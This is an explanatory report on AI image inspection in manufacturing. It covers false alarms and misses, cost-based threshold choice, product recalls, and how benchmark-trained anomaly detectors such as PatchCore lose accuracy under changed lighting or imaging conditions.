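# Image-reading AI in industry: failure costs, human oversight and the need for robustness guarantees

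## What do image-reading models do in industry, and who acts on their output?

Image-reading models are computer programs that take in a picture and output a judgement about it, such as whether a weld has a crack, a scan shows a tumour or a person is standing in the road. Nearly all current models use deep learning, in which an automatic procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside a network until its outputs fit a large set of example images, without anyone writing rules for what a crack looks like. Factories use these models to inspect products, hospitals to read scans, and vehicle makers to detect obstacles. In some of these uses the output triggers an action automatically, while in others it goes to an inspector, radiologist or driver, who decides what to do.

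Image-reading systems make two kinds of mistake. A miss occurs when the system fails to report a defect, tumour, person or obstacle that is in the image; factories call this an escape. A false alarm occurs when the system reports a problem in a sound part or a clear scene; factories call this a false reject. Whether a system is worth having depends on how often it makes each mistake, how serious the consequences are, and whether anyone can catch it.

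Few manufacturers use image recognition yet. In 2024, 2.7% of EU manufacturers with ten or more employees used it for any purpose, and 10.6% used AI of any kind, according to the OECD's *AI in manufacturing*, a chapter of its *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two US surveys asked only about AI of any kind. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.8% of US manufacturing plants reported some use as of 2021. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) put use among all US businesses at about 18% in April 2026, with manufacturing among the lagging sectors and production among the business functions least likely to involve AI. These surveys count firms or plants, not products. Large firms adopt AI more often than small ones and inspect far more parts,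 so the share of goods inspected with image recognition is probably higher than 2.7%.

### From the camera to the reject arm

*Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine for a pharmaceutical line that follows the usual steps. It inspects plastic strips of five liquid-filled vials. A carousel moves each strip past a camera, and the system keeps three frames. Software cuts each frame into 20 greyscale patches, four per vial, which makes 60 per strip. The model gives each patch a score for how abnormal it looks, and if even one score exceeds a set threshold, the whole strip counts as a reject. All this has to happen in the 500 milliseconds between one strip's pictures and the next. On a typical line, the verdict then goes to a controller, which uses an arm or an air jet to remove rejected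 parts from the belt.

The one-patch rule has a price. It gives a defect many chances to show up, and it gives a sound strip just as many chances to fail. Suppose that one sound patch in 1,000 scored over the threshold and that patches erred independently of one another. About 6% of sound strips would then end up as scrap, and to hold that figure to 2% the model could afford only about one bad call in 3,000 patches. (Three frames of the same vial are not independent, so the real penalty is smaller.)

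One way to reduce false rejects is to put a layer of ordinary rules between the model and the reject decision. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) describes a station that photographs a shiny cylindrical component from 18 angles, 20 degrees apart. The rules set aside any detection whose size, position, category and number fall within set limits, and the station then combines the remaining detections from the 18 views. The rules reduced false rejects and added almost no delay, and the station as a whole took 27.3% less time per component than manual inspection had. The engineers who wrote the rules made part of the decision, because a component may pass even if the model finds a scratch on it.

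### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

A classifier learns from images that people have labelled as sound or defective, often with the type of defect. The 2025 review *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* lists a classifier that sorted ceramic pieces into two classes with 98% accuracy in a stoneware factory. The OECD cites welding inspection with detection accuracy above 99% under industrial conditions.

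An anomaly detector learns only from images of sound products and scores how far a new image departs from them. Ferrari and colleagues built theirs around a network that compresses each patch and then redraws it. Because the network has practised on sound vials alone, it redraws a flawed region badly, and the mismatch supplies the score:

φ = 1 − SSIM(X, X̂)

Here X is the original patch, X̂ is the redrawn one, and SSIM is a standard index of structural similarity that equals 1 when two images are identical. A perfectly redrawn patch therefore scores 0. Other detectors instead pass the image through a network that converts it into a list of numbers, called features, and measure their distance from the features of known good images. A factory robot in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) uses such a check, which raises an alarm when the distance to the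 nearest stored example passes a threshold. This distance is harder for an engineer to interpret than a redrawn picture, and the store of examples can become too large for the machine's computer.

The shortage of defects favours the anomaly detector. If 1% of a line's parts are defective, the manufacturer has to photograph 50,000 parts to collect 500 defective ones, and a flaw that accounts for one defect in fifty will appear in that collection about ten times. Defects can also be unevenly spread across products, as data from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which makes specialised components for US national security work, show. Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, used 1,224 images of reflective metal parts, 94 of them defective, in three groups that differ in colour. All 13 chipped parts belonged to one group and all 17 parts with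 voids to another. A classifier trained on the remaining group would have had no examples of either flaw. In principle, an anomaly detector can flag a chip without such examples, because a chip differs from a sound surface.

Images of faultless products, by contrast, are easy to obtain. The experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) used a model trained on 50 faultless images for each of four types of circuit board. Ferrari and colleagues drew 2.8 million training patches from only 782 strips.

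However, an anomaly detector reacts to any departure from the norm, even a harmless one, so the model has to learn that bubbles formed in the vials during handling and droplets clinging above the liquid are normal. Someone also still needs defective samples to choose the threshold; the vial team tuned theirs on a separate set that contained both good and bad strips. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026) instead keeps the classifier and uses an image generator to create images of the missing defects, though its results are preliminary.

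### Counting the errors on one line

A hypothetical production line makes 10,000 parts, of which 100 are defective. Its inspection system has a sensitivity (the share of real problems it reports) of 95% and a specificity (the share of sound cases it passes) of 98%.

| | Defective parts | Sound parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 95 | 198 (false alarms) | 293 |
| Passed | 5 (misses) | 9,702 | 9,707 |
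| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The system has done real work: defective parts made up 1% of what came in and make up 0.05% of what goes out. Yet only 95 of its 293 alarms are real, about a third. Sound parts outnumber defective ones by 99 to 1, so 2% of the sound parts is a bigger pile than 95% of the defective ones. If p stands for the share of parts that are defective,

share of alarms that are real = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

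By this formula, the share of alarms that are real falls as the factory makes fewer defective parts. If it improves its process until only one part in 1,000 is defective, and the model doesn't change, that share drops to about 4.5%.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. The same model might then reach 99% sensitivity with 90% specificity, so misses would fall from 5 to 1 and false alarms would rise from 198 to 990. Choosing the better setting requires estimating how much each kind of mistake costs.

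Because the threshold is adjustable, researchers often report a figure that does not depend on it, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen defective image scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. The AUROC can make a system look better than it is. The invented line has 100 defective parts and 9,900 sound ones, which makes 990,000 pairs of one defective and one sound part. If a model ranks 99 of the defective parts perfectly but scores the last one below every sound part, it gets 9,900 pairs wrong, or 1%, and its AUROC is still 99%. If that last part's flaw is of a recurring kind, the model will keep missing it.

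### Who acts on the output

In automation, the model's output takes effect without a person. NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026) describes an example at the GE Appliances plant in LaFayette, Georgia, where cameras watch the assembly of ovens and cooktops. When a camera picks up an anomaly, such as the wrong gasket on an oven, the system shuts down that part of the line without anyone's approval and plays loud music, and staff come running to find and fix the fault. A false alarm therefore halts production before anyone has looked at the part.

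Automation rarely removes people entirely. The robot in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* runs its own checks during production. Its check for soldering failures, which infers a bad joint from a later insertion step instead of looking at the solder, caught 78% of them. People still have to inspect the work periodically to find the rest.

In a referral arrangement, the system passes parts that are clearly sound, rejects those that are clearly defective, and sends doubtful cases to a person. This requires either two thresholds, where automation needs one, or a model that attaches a measure of uncertainty to each answer. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* takes the second approach, with a classifier that sends ambiguous units to human review. The paper is work in progress and proposes a design for factory use, but does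 not yet report on a deployment. Even a careful reviewer cannot catch a defective part to which the model confidently gives a low defect score, because the system never refers that part for review.

In assistance, a person decides after seeing the model's output. Inspectors at Los Alamos used to open each image in a viewer and type their verdict into a spreadsheet. Szklarzewski and colleagues built them software that overlays a heatmap on areas of the image with high anomaly scores, while another model outlines the suspect region. The inspector accepts, rejects or redraws the outline, and separately makes the final decision on whether the part passes. When the team wrote, the tool was in initial operational testing, and they had not yet measured whether it made inspection faster or more consistent.

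Real installations often combine automated decisions with human review. A factory can let the model pass parts unaided and have a person re-examine only the rejects. On the invented production line, this cuts the number of parts a person inspects from 10,000 to 293, and a careful inspector could rescue all 198 sound parts among them. The 5 defective parts the model missed would still ship, because nobody re-examines parts that pass.

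Even with an operator at the station, it can be unclear whether the person or the model is making the decision. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) reports on a test cell for extractor hoods at the Silverline factory, where the time to check each unit fell from 82 seconds to 61. Eye-tracking showed that operators looked at the component 82% less often. This makes the operator's work easier, but it also leaves them with less evidence of their own for disagreeing with the model.

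### Accuracy, robustness and guarantees

Average accuracy is the share of correct answers over one set of images. On the hypothetical production line, it is (95 + 9,702) / 10,000, or just under 98%. A system that passed every part without inspecting it would score 99%. So the stoneware factory's 98% means little unless we know what share of its pieces were defective.

Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when its inputs change in ways that should not alter the answer, such as a slightly crooked part, a new lamp, or an equally good batch of metal from another supplier. A distribution shift is a difference between the images used to build a model and those it processes in use. High average accuracy does not imply robustness. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) starts from the problem that detectors with near-perfect benchmark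 results do not stay accurate once deployed.

The Los Alamos benchmark also suggests that a factory choosing a detector from its results on one group of parts could choose badly for another. Szklarzewski and colleagues trained 19 anomaly detectors separately on each of their three colour groups and graded them with macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weighs misses against false alarms and counts sound and defective parts equally. A detector called CFlow scored 0.863 on one group and 0.170 on another. PatchCore, the best detector on the third group, scored 0.500 on the group where CFlow scored 0.170. That group's test set held only 49 images, 10 of them defective, so the individual scores are rough. Because each detector was retrained for each group, the results show how well a method carries over to new conditions, not how one finished model performs when conditions change.

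A robustness guarantee is a statement, proved or statistically supported under stated assumptions, that errors stay within a bound for a defined set of inputs. A proof might show that no change of up to two grey levels in any pixel can turn a particular reject into a pass. A statistical guarantee might state with 95% confidence that the system misses at most 8% of defects, provided that future parts come from the same process as the tested ones. A robustness test counts errors only on the changes tried, whereas a proof covers every change in the defined set. A proof does not cover inputs outside that set, so one about two grey levels is no help when a supplier switches to a glossier coating.

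A model's output can be guaranteed stable and still be wrong. The system that passes every part is provably robust, since no change to the image can alter its verdict, but it misses all 100 defects.

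## What does a wrong decision cost?

A false alarm costs money within minutes, and the loss is easy to count at the inspection station. A missed defect costs nothing at first, and the factory may learn of it only months later from a customer or a fire investigator, if at all.

### False alarms

A false alarm costs least when someone rechecks the rejected part, finds nothing wrong and puts it back. If nobody rechecks it, the factory scraps a sound part and loses everything it has spent on that part so far. If the alarm stops the line, as at the GE Appliances plant, the cost depends mainly on how long the stop lasts and little on what the part is worth.

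ZF, a German supplier of vehicle components, makes clutch springs for commercial vehicles. A robot positions each spring under a dome of cameras, and an operator re-examines every reject by eye and touch. *Production-Ready End-to-End Visual Quality Inspection for Defect Detection on Surfaces*, by Trampert, Masiak and colleagues, compares the plant's conventional image-processing software with a deep learning system run in parallel on 9,020 springs. The old software wrongly rejected 16.83% of them, causing about 1,500 unnecessary re-inspections. The new system wrongly rejected 2.80%, or about 250 springs, and ZF shut the old one down.

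Part of the gain came from how the team labelled its training images. They split the defect-free patches into 12,638 ordinary ones and 2,962 of the kind that cause false rejects, trained the model on three classes, and merged the two defect-free classes for the final decision. This halved the error rate. The system also works in three stages. A fast, deliberately oversensitive network scans the whole image, then slower, more accurate networks re-examine only the areas it flagged. This automates much of the re-inspection that the operator would otherwise do.

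Reducing false rejects is only worthwhile if it doesn't let more defective springs through, so ZF's quality assurance staff first approved a test set of 386 springs, 88 of them defective. Neither system passed a defective spring. That is encouraging, but a system that missed one defect in 30 would still catch all 88 about one time in 20. Maintaining the saving also required updating the models. After about a year, the original models had an error rate of 4.42% on the 16,153 most recent springs, against 2.58% for models the team had kept updating.

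False alarms stop equipment at a Swedish car plant, where a fixed camera checks the lines of glue that join sheet-metal parts. The camera often flags good glue, mostly because the lighting is inconsistent, according to *Comparison of unsupervised image anomaly detection models for sheet metal glue lines* (Chen, Bandaru and colleagues, 2025). Maintenance staff then have to check the glue and restart the machine. The plant keeps its false-alarm rate confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate what the stoppages cost.

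Chen and colleagues compared 17 anomaly detectors on images from the plant. The best had an AUROC of 98.5%, and on the part they studied most closely, it accepted every defect-free image that the existing system had flagged as defective. The evidence on missed defects is weaker, because the team made the test defects by warping pictures of good glue lines in an image editor.

Their results also show that F1, a popular score that combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are real, can be misleading. One detector had an AUROC of 13%, far worse than guessing, but an F1 of 0.943. Several other weak detectors got the same F1. These detectors probably flagged every image, which would give an F1 of 0.943 if about 89% of the test images were defective. On a line where 1% of parts are defective, flagging every part would reject everything and give an F1 of 0.02.

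Frequent false alarms can also make operators careless with real ones. On the invented line, two alarms in three are false. Suppose inspectors get used to this and wrongly clear one in 20 of the correctly flagged parts. Almost five more defective parts would then ship per 10,000, doubling the number of misses. At the prices used below, those extra misses would cost about €2,400, while re-inspecting all 198 false alarms costs €990.

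### Misses

If the factory finds a missed defect at the next station, it reworks one part. If it finds the defect after assembly, it has to take the product apart. If the defect turns up after sale, the manufacturer pays for a warranty repair, or for a recall if the flaw is dangerous, and by then people may already have been hurt.

Recalls are expensive partly because manufacturers often cannot tell which products are defective. In 2023 Honda recalled about 300,000 cars because some front seat-belt pretensioners, which tighten the belt in a crash, lacked a rivet. The rivet had been skipped during assembly, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-782*, a filing with the US road-safety regulator. Honda estimated that no more than 1% of the cars had the defect, according to OPB's *Honda recalls 300,000 cars and SUVs over missing seat belt component* (2023). Dealers therefore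 had to examine about 300,000 cars to find at most 3,000 defective ones. If each examination costs €50 (an invented figure), Honda would spend at least €5,000 to find each defective car, before repairing any.

Good inspection records make the search for defective parts cheaper. In July 2026 Hyundai recalled just six IONIQ 5 cars in the United States because their batteries contained cells with misaligned electrodes, which can cause a short circuit and a fire. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V432* (2026), Hyundai studied the battery supplier's manufacturing process and vision-based quality control system, worked out how to search historical records for misaligned electrodes, and used traceability data to match the cells to cars. It estimated that all six had the defect. Hyundai knew of no fires in the US, but Kia's *Basis of Safety Defect Determination* (2026) links battery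 fires in its EV6 in Korea to misaligned electrodes.

The supplier had tightened the tolerances of its automated inspection system in January 2026, in effect lowering the threshold for reporting a problem. This suggests that the earlier setting had let such cells through, although Hyundai does not state this in its filing.

Specialists can overlook a defect even when it is visible in an image. Between January 2024 and August 2025, Volkswagen learned of five fires or overheating incidents in its electric ID.4, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V028* (2026). In June 2025, the battery supplier examined modules from three of the cars with CT, which builds a three-dimensional picture from X-rays, and found no cause. In September, it took other damaged modules apart and found a shifted electrode. When its analysts rechecked the CT images, they could see the same fault.

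Volkswagen recalled the affected cars in December 2025. The supplier kept searching and found a second production fault, which wasn't linked to any known incident but led to the recall of 670 more cars in January 2026. The recalls also inconvenienced drivers, whom Volkswagen asked to limit charging to 80%, avoid fast chargers and park outdoors until the repair. Ford recalled 940 F-150 Lightning trucks in the US over the same type of defect.

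None of these filings lists an image-reading model as the cause of the miss. The clearest case of a faulty vision system comes from Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, where an automated scanner was supposed to verify that each Model Y carried a label stating its weight limits. The scanner worked unreliably from November 2025 to April 2026, and cars left the factory without the label (Quartz, 2026). A quality check on 17 April found one missing label, and engineers traced the problem to the scanner. Tesla repaired it and added a human verification step. The regulator had received no complaints of crashes or injuries. The scanner may not have used deep learning, but the case shows that an unnoticed fault in an automated check can let the same defect through for five months.

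Defective products can also get past an inspection system. Samsung SDI, a Korean battery maker, installed X-ray inspection in November 2021, but defective cells may still have reached cars because of the cells' complex structure, according to Automotive Dive. Samsung SDI suspected tiny defects in the separator, the thin layer between a cell's electrodes, in the Ford vehicles covered by NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-007*. Human inspection had not been reliable for larger parts, though. In an earlier recall over busbars, the metal strips that carry current between cells, Samsung SDI said that a sub-supplier had replaced naked-eye inspection with a vision system in October 2021.

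The Chevrolet Bolt battery recalls show how expensive a defect can be, although this one was in the manufacture of the battery cells and had nothing to do with AI. In 2021 General Motors put the cost of the recalls at about $2.0 billion for some 140,000 cars, or around $14,000 per car. Most of those cars presumably had sound batteries. Repairs can also take years. NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 21V560* (2025) shows that dealers had repaired 52,996 of the 57,414 cars in one of the recalls by July 2025, nearly four years after the first notices went out.

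General Motors expected LG, which supplied the cells, to pay $1.9 billion of the $2.0 billion. The same missed defect can therefore cost a carmaker and its supplier very different amounts, depending on their contract. If each counts only its own share, both will spend too little on preventing it.

### From prices to a threshold

Once each mistake has a price, the expected cost of a system's errors over a batch of parts is

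expected cost = misses × c_miss + false alarms × c_false

where c_miss is the cost per miss and c_false the cost per false alarm. The formula leaves out what the factory pays even when the system is right, such as the scrap value of a defective part that it catches. So c_miss should be the extra cost of missing a defect compared with catching it at the station.

The same two prices determine the best threshold. Let q be the probability that a part is defective, given its image. Reporting the part is a mistake with probability 1 − q, so it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c_false. Passing it has an expected cost of q × c_miss. Reporting is cheaper when

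q × c_miss > (1 − q) × c_false

which rearranges to

q > c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

Suppose that a miss on the invented line costs €500 and a false alarm €5. The threshold for rejecting a part is then a defect probability of 5/505, or about 1%. Because a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms, the system should reject even a part that is 98% likely to be sound.

The table prices several ways of running the line, per 10,000 parts. Its last column raises the cost of a miss to €5,000.

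| | Misses | False alarms | Cost at €500 per miss | Cost at €5,000 per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation (95% sensitivity, 98% specificity) | 5 | 198 | €3,490 | €25,990 |
| Lower threshold (99%, 90%) | 1 | 990 | €5,450 | €9,950 |
| Changed lighting (80%, 90%) | 20 | 990 | €14,950 | €104,950 |
| Pass every part | 100 | 0 | €50,000 | €500,000 |
| Reject every part for re-inspection | 0 | 9,900 | €49,500 | €49,500 |

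At €500 per miss, lowering the threshold loses money even though it prevents four out of five misses. Only 4 of the 796 extra rejects are defective, which is 0.5%, below the 1% needed to break even. At €5,000 per miss, the best threshold drops to 0.1%, and the extra rejects save much more than they cost.

To choose between these two settings, the factory only needs to know whether a miss costs more than €990. Lowering the threshold prevents 4 misses but adds 792 false alarms, which cost €3,960, or €990 per miss prevented. A manager who is unsure whether a miss costs €300 or €700 can keep the higher threshold, because it is cheaper in either case.

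The cost of a false alarm matters just as much. If each false alarm stops the line and costs €50, while a miss still costs €500, the threshold rises to about 9%. A plant that halts production for each reject should therefore use a higher threshold than a plant that re-inspects rejects at a side table, even if both run the same model.

All this assumes that q is a real probability, and a model's raw score usually is not. If a classifier learned from equal numbers of sound and defective images, and its outputs match the frequencies in those images, an output of 50% means that the picture looks equally typical of both groups. In that case, q is still the line's own defect rate of 1%. An anomaly detector's score is not a probability at all. To convert it to one, the factory has to take labelled parts and count how often those with a given score are defective. A change in lighting can invalidate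 that count.

### Does the cost rise tenfold at each stage?

The filings for the recalls above show that the cost of a defect depends on how much the manufacturer has to replace and how precisely it can find the affected products. Hyundai and Volkswagen both had misaligned electrodes in cells from the same corporate group, but Hyundai replaces the entire battery system in each car, while Volkswagen replaces only the affected modules. Hyundai had to recall only six cars because the records were good, whereas Honda recalled some 300,000 for a defect in at most 3,000. Quality managers often say that a defect costs ten times as much to fix at each later stage of production. Fixing it later usually does cost more, but these recalls give little reason to expect a constant factor. The filings don't break costs down by stage, so we can't use them to calculate a better multiplier.

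A wrong cost multiplier at the last stage can badly distort the threshold. Suppose the next station catches 90% of missed defects at €50 each, the final test catches 9% at €500 each, and 1% reach customers. By the tenfold rule, defects that reach customers cost €5,000 each, so the average miss costs €140 and the best threshold is about 3.4%. For the average to reach the €500 assumed above, a defect that reaches a customer must cost €41,000, or 82 times as much as one caught at the final test. These rare defects would then account for more than four-fifths of the average cost.

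This makes the average hard to estimate from ordinary records, because a factory can count its reworked parts every week but may see a serious recall only once in a decade. If 2% of misses reached customers instead of 1%, at the same €41,000 each, the average would rise to about €910 and the threshold would fall to 0.55%. It is safer to calculate the threshold for several plausible values than to rely on one.

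The formula also assumes that every miss costs the same. Missing five unrelated defects may lead to five warranty repairs, but if a model misses the same dangerous flaw five times, the manufacturer may have to recall everything the line made that year. A model that keeps missing the same kind of flaw is therefore worse than its total number of misses suggests, and the formula should assign a higher cost to missing flaws that could trigger a recall.

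Some manufacturers will not put a price on an injury. They can reasonably set a limit on missed defects instead, then reduce false alarms as far as that limit allows. ZF's engineers did this, aiming to cut false rejects while letting no defective spring through. Guaranteeing zero misses would require rejecting every part, since no real system is certain about any of them. In practice, the requirement meant zero misses on the 88 defective springs in the approved test.

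### What robustness is worth

Suppose the lighting over the invented line changes and the model's sensitivity falls to 80% and its specificity to 90%. The errors then cost €14,950 per 10,000 parts instead of €3,490. Robustness to this change is therefore worth €11,460 per 10,000 parts for as long as the change lasts. Of this, €7,500 comes from 15 extra misses and €3,960 from 792 extra false alarms. Even in poor light, using the system is far cheaper than passing every part uninspected, so switching it off would be the wrong response.

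The yearly value of robustness to bad light depends on how often the light is bad. If the line makes 10,000 parts a day on 250 days a year and the light is bad 5% of the time, that robustness is worth about €143,000 a year. This is the most the factory should pay for any solution, whether a better model or a hood over the camera. At the Swedish glue station, where uneven light causes most of the false alarms, the hood might well be the better purchase.

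Staff will see only part of this loss when it happens. Rejects rise from 293 to 1,070 per 10,000 parts, and an operator notices the growing pile within the hour, but the 15 extra defective parts leave unnoticed with the good ones. A supervisor may be tempted to clear the pile by raising the threshold, which reduces false alarms but adds misses that nobody sees. At these prices, each extra miss cancels the saving from 100 fewer false alarms.

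## Why do models that pass their tests fail on the production line?

The lighting change on the hypothetical production line was assumed, but real inspection models lose accuracy in much the same way. Ordinary tests rarely reveal the problem because the test images usually come from the same camera, lamp and batches of parts as the training images.

In *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing*, Bauer, Geng and colleagues (2025) show how much a model's score depends on the choice of test images. They photographed 46 parts from two used car gearboxes, cut the pictures into 15,588 patches, labelled each patch acceptable or defective, and trained several classifiers. When they split the patches at random into training and test sets, every fully trained model had an F1 above 96%. When they tested on a category of part that was missing from the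 training set, such as synchronizer collars, the average F1 was between 63% and 71%. The random split had put pictures of the same gears in both sets, so a model could score well without learning what wear looks like on an unfamiliar part.

Some testing habits further inflate a model's scores. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), a study from the car-parts maker Valeo and the chipmaker Intel, criticises researchers who stop training when the model does best on the test images. The stopping point can make a large difference. On one set of production images, a detector called SimpleNet had an AUROC of 68.4% after a fixed amount of training and 82.5% when the team used separate validation images to choose the stopping point. Other researchers crop the edges off every picture, which removes false alarms near the border along with any defects there.

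### How PatchCore works

Much of the evidence on changed conditions concerns PatchCore, an anomaly detector that Roth, Pemula and colleagues introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021). PatchCore passes each image of a defect-free part through a network already trained to recognise everyday objects in photographs, without retraining it on the product. For each small patch of the image, the network produces features that describe edges, textures and simple shapes. PatchCore takes these features from the middle layers, because the final layers are too specialised in telling everyday objects apart. It also averages each patch's features with those of its neighbours, so that it matters less if the part is slightly out of position.

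PatchCore then stores these features as its record of what sound parts look like. According to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, 200 to 300 training images of a product produce about 200,000 patches, which is too many to search quickly. PatchCore therefore keeps a small selection, sometimes only 1%, by repeatedly adding the patch that differs most from those already selected. A random sample would mostly contain the most common surfaces and could leave out a rare but harmless one, such as a stamped serial number.

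To inspect a new part, PatchCore compares every patch of its image with the store and finds the nearest match. The largest of these distances is the score for the whole image:

score = max over patches p of [ min over stored patches m of ‖p − m‖ ]

Here ‖p − m‖ is the distance between two lists of features. The original version raises the score somewhat if the nearest stored patch is itself unusual. The patch with the largest distance shows where the suspected defect is.

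This simple method does very well on MVTec AD, the standard benchmark, which has 5,354 images of 15 products and materials. Roth and colleagues reported an AUROC of up to 99.6%. The benchmark's makers photographed the objects under controlled conditions and damaged some of them on purpose to create the defects.

### What a dimmer lamp does to the score

PatchCore's calculation does not distinguish a scratch from a shadow. If the lamp dims, the features of nearly every patch change, and so do their distances to the patches stored under the brighter lamp. If the camera moves, edges change size and direction, and the picture may show a side of the part that was not in any training image. PatchCore scores an image by the largest distance among its patches, of which there are typically 784, so one new reflection on a curved edge can cause it to reject a good part.

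Suppose sound parts normally score between 1 and 2, scratched parts score between 3 and 4, and the threshold is 2.5. If the lamp dims and every score rises by 2, sound parts will score between 3 and 4, and the system will reject all of them. Scratched parts will score between 5 and 6, so the detector will still rank every scratched part above every sound one. Moving the threshold to 4.5 would solve the problem.

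But dim light may also hide the scratch. If sound and scratched parts both score between 3 and 4, no threshold can separate them, so the factory has to fix the lamp. An operator sees the same pile of rejects in both cases, so someone has to run known defective parts through the station in the dim light and compare their scores with those of sound parts.

### Changed conditions or harder products?

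Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built a dataset to study this problem on aircraft engine blades (*Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift*, 2023). Inspectors examine the blades through small holes in the engine, so the light and angle depend on the hole's position. The dataset's still-image part, AeBAD-S, has 521 training images of sound blades and four test sets. One test set matches the training conditions, with 230 sound and 459 defective images, and the other three change the background, the lighting or the viewpoint. All four detectors the team examined gave higher anomaly scores to sound areas of the blades when conditions changed.

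The detector PatchCore has an AUROC of 99.1% on MVTec AD and 71.0% on AeBAD-S, a dataset of blades, according to figures in Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), *SPARC*. Han and colleagues warn against attributing this 28-point gap to changed conditions, because the two datasets also differ in their products, defects and general difficulty. Baitieva and colleagues measured the effect of the conditions alone. On the blades, PatchCore scored 71.9% when the conditions matched those in training and an average of 70.3% when they did not, a drop of only 1.6 points. Most of the gap arises because the blades, which appear at different sizes and angles, are hard to inspect even in familiar conditions. Changed conditions affected other detectors more. GLASS, for example, fell from 72.7% to 55.6%.

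*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) presents a newer benchmark of more than 8,000 images from eight inspection scenarios. Some objects are transparent or overlapping, some defects are extremely small, and some test images have lighting that doesn't appear in the training images. None of the detectors evaluated reached an average AU-PRO of 60%.

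AU-PRO, the area under the per-region overlap curve, measures how well a detector locates defects. Per-region overlap is the share of each defect's pixels that the detector marks, averaged over all defects, so a pinhole counts as much as a large dent. Lowering the detection threshold raises the overlap but also marks more defect-free pixels. AU-PRO is the average overlap as the proportion of defect-free pixels marked rises from zero to a limit, usually 30%. PatchCore's AU-PRO is 92.7% on MVTec AD and 53.8% on MVTec AD 2, but again the two datasets differ in both products and lighting.

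Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) come closer to separating the two in *Reproducing INP-Former*. They trained the INP-Former detector on each benchmark and got an AUROC of 99.7% on MVTec AD and 63.4% on MVTec AD 2. When they sorted the MVTec AD 2 images by lighting, the AUROC was only 68.2% even under regular lighting. Underexposure lowered it by 4 points, while overexposure did no harm. Each condition had only 4 to 12 images of defect-free items per product, so small differences could be chance, but lighting clearly explains little of the gap.

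The best detector for a factory can still depend on its lighting. Liang and Osorio Rivera also list published results on hidden test images, with the stricter AU-PRO limit of 5% wrongly marked pixels. Under regular lighting, PatchCore scored 41.9% and a fast detector called EfficientAD scored a similar 40.0%. Under mixed lighting, PatchCore fell to 35.8% and EfficientAD to 25.3%. *SuperAD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that stores features from a newer network and lost even less in relative terms. Its F1 for marking defective pixels fell from 47.8% to 43.2%, with only 16 stored images per product.

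Real defects can be a harder test than changed light. Baitieva and colleagues calculated what share of sound parts a detector passes when its threshold is set to miss 2% of the defective ones. On production images with more than 20 types of real defect, PatchCore had the highest AUROC of eight detectors, at 88.0%, but would pass only 16.5% of the sound parts. On the invented line, that means 2 misses and about 8,270 false alarms per 10,000 parts, which is not much better than re-inspecting every part. MMR had a slightly lower AUROC, at 87.6%, but would pass 27.6% of the sound parts.

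### The same parts in darker and smaller images

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of imaging conditions is to keep the parts the same and change only the images. Efe and Temizel (2026) did this in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, for detectors that look for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. The benchmark they used, MVTec LOCO, covers five products, including a box with 15 compartments that should each hold exactly one pushpin. They randomly assigned each test image one of seven treatments: no change, darkening by 20%, 40% or 60%, or shrinking by 5%, 10% or 15% with the border filled in. They repeated the random assignment 100 times and averaged the results.

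None of these changes adds or removes a pushpin, but the AUROCs of the two most accurate detectors tested still fell, from 97.7% to 68.1% for CSAD and from 96.4% to 62.3% for SALAD. The middle column of the table gives the average AUROC when the detector only has to rank images with the same treatment against one another.

| Detector | Unaltered images | Each treatment separately | Treatments mixed |
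|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7% | 75.0% | 68.1% |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 85.6% | 62.3% |
| LogSAD | 89.2% | 77.5% | 73.9% |
| PatchCore | 75.4% | 68.3% | 65.7% |
| Classifier trained on similar changes | 94.9% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Classifier trained without them | 93.2% | 92.8% | 92.5% |

SALAD's loss comes mostly from shifted scores. It still ranks dark images fairly well against other dark images, but a sound part in a dark image can score higher than a faulty part in a bright one. A factory could recover much of the loss by measuring the light and using a different threshold for each level. SALAD's true loss may be larger, because one of its inputs came from the unaltered images. CSAD's problem is worse, because most of its loss remains even among images altered in the same way. Adjusting thresholds can't recover that loss, so the factory would have to keep the lamp and camera as they were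 during training.

The two detectors that scored highest on unaltered images also had the largest drops in score. LogSAD trailed them by 7 to 8 points on unaltered images but overtook both on mixed images. A factory that chooses a detector by its score on unaltered images could therefore end up with one of the more fragile systems.

### Training on artificial defects

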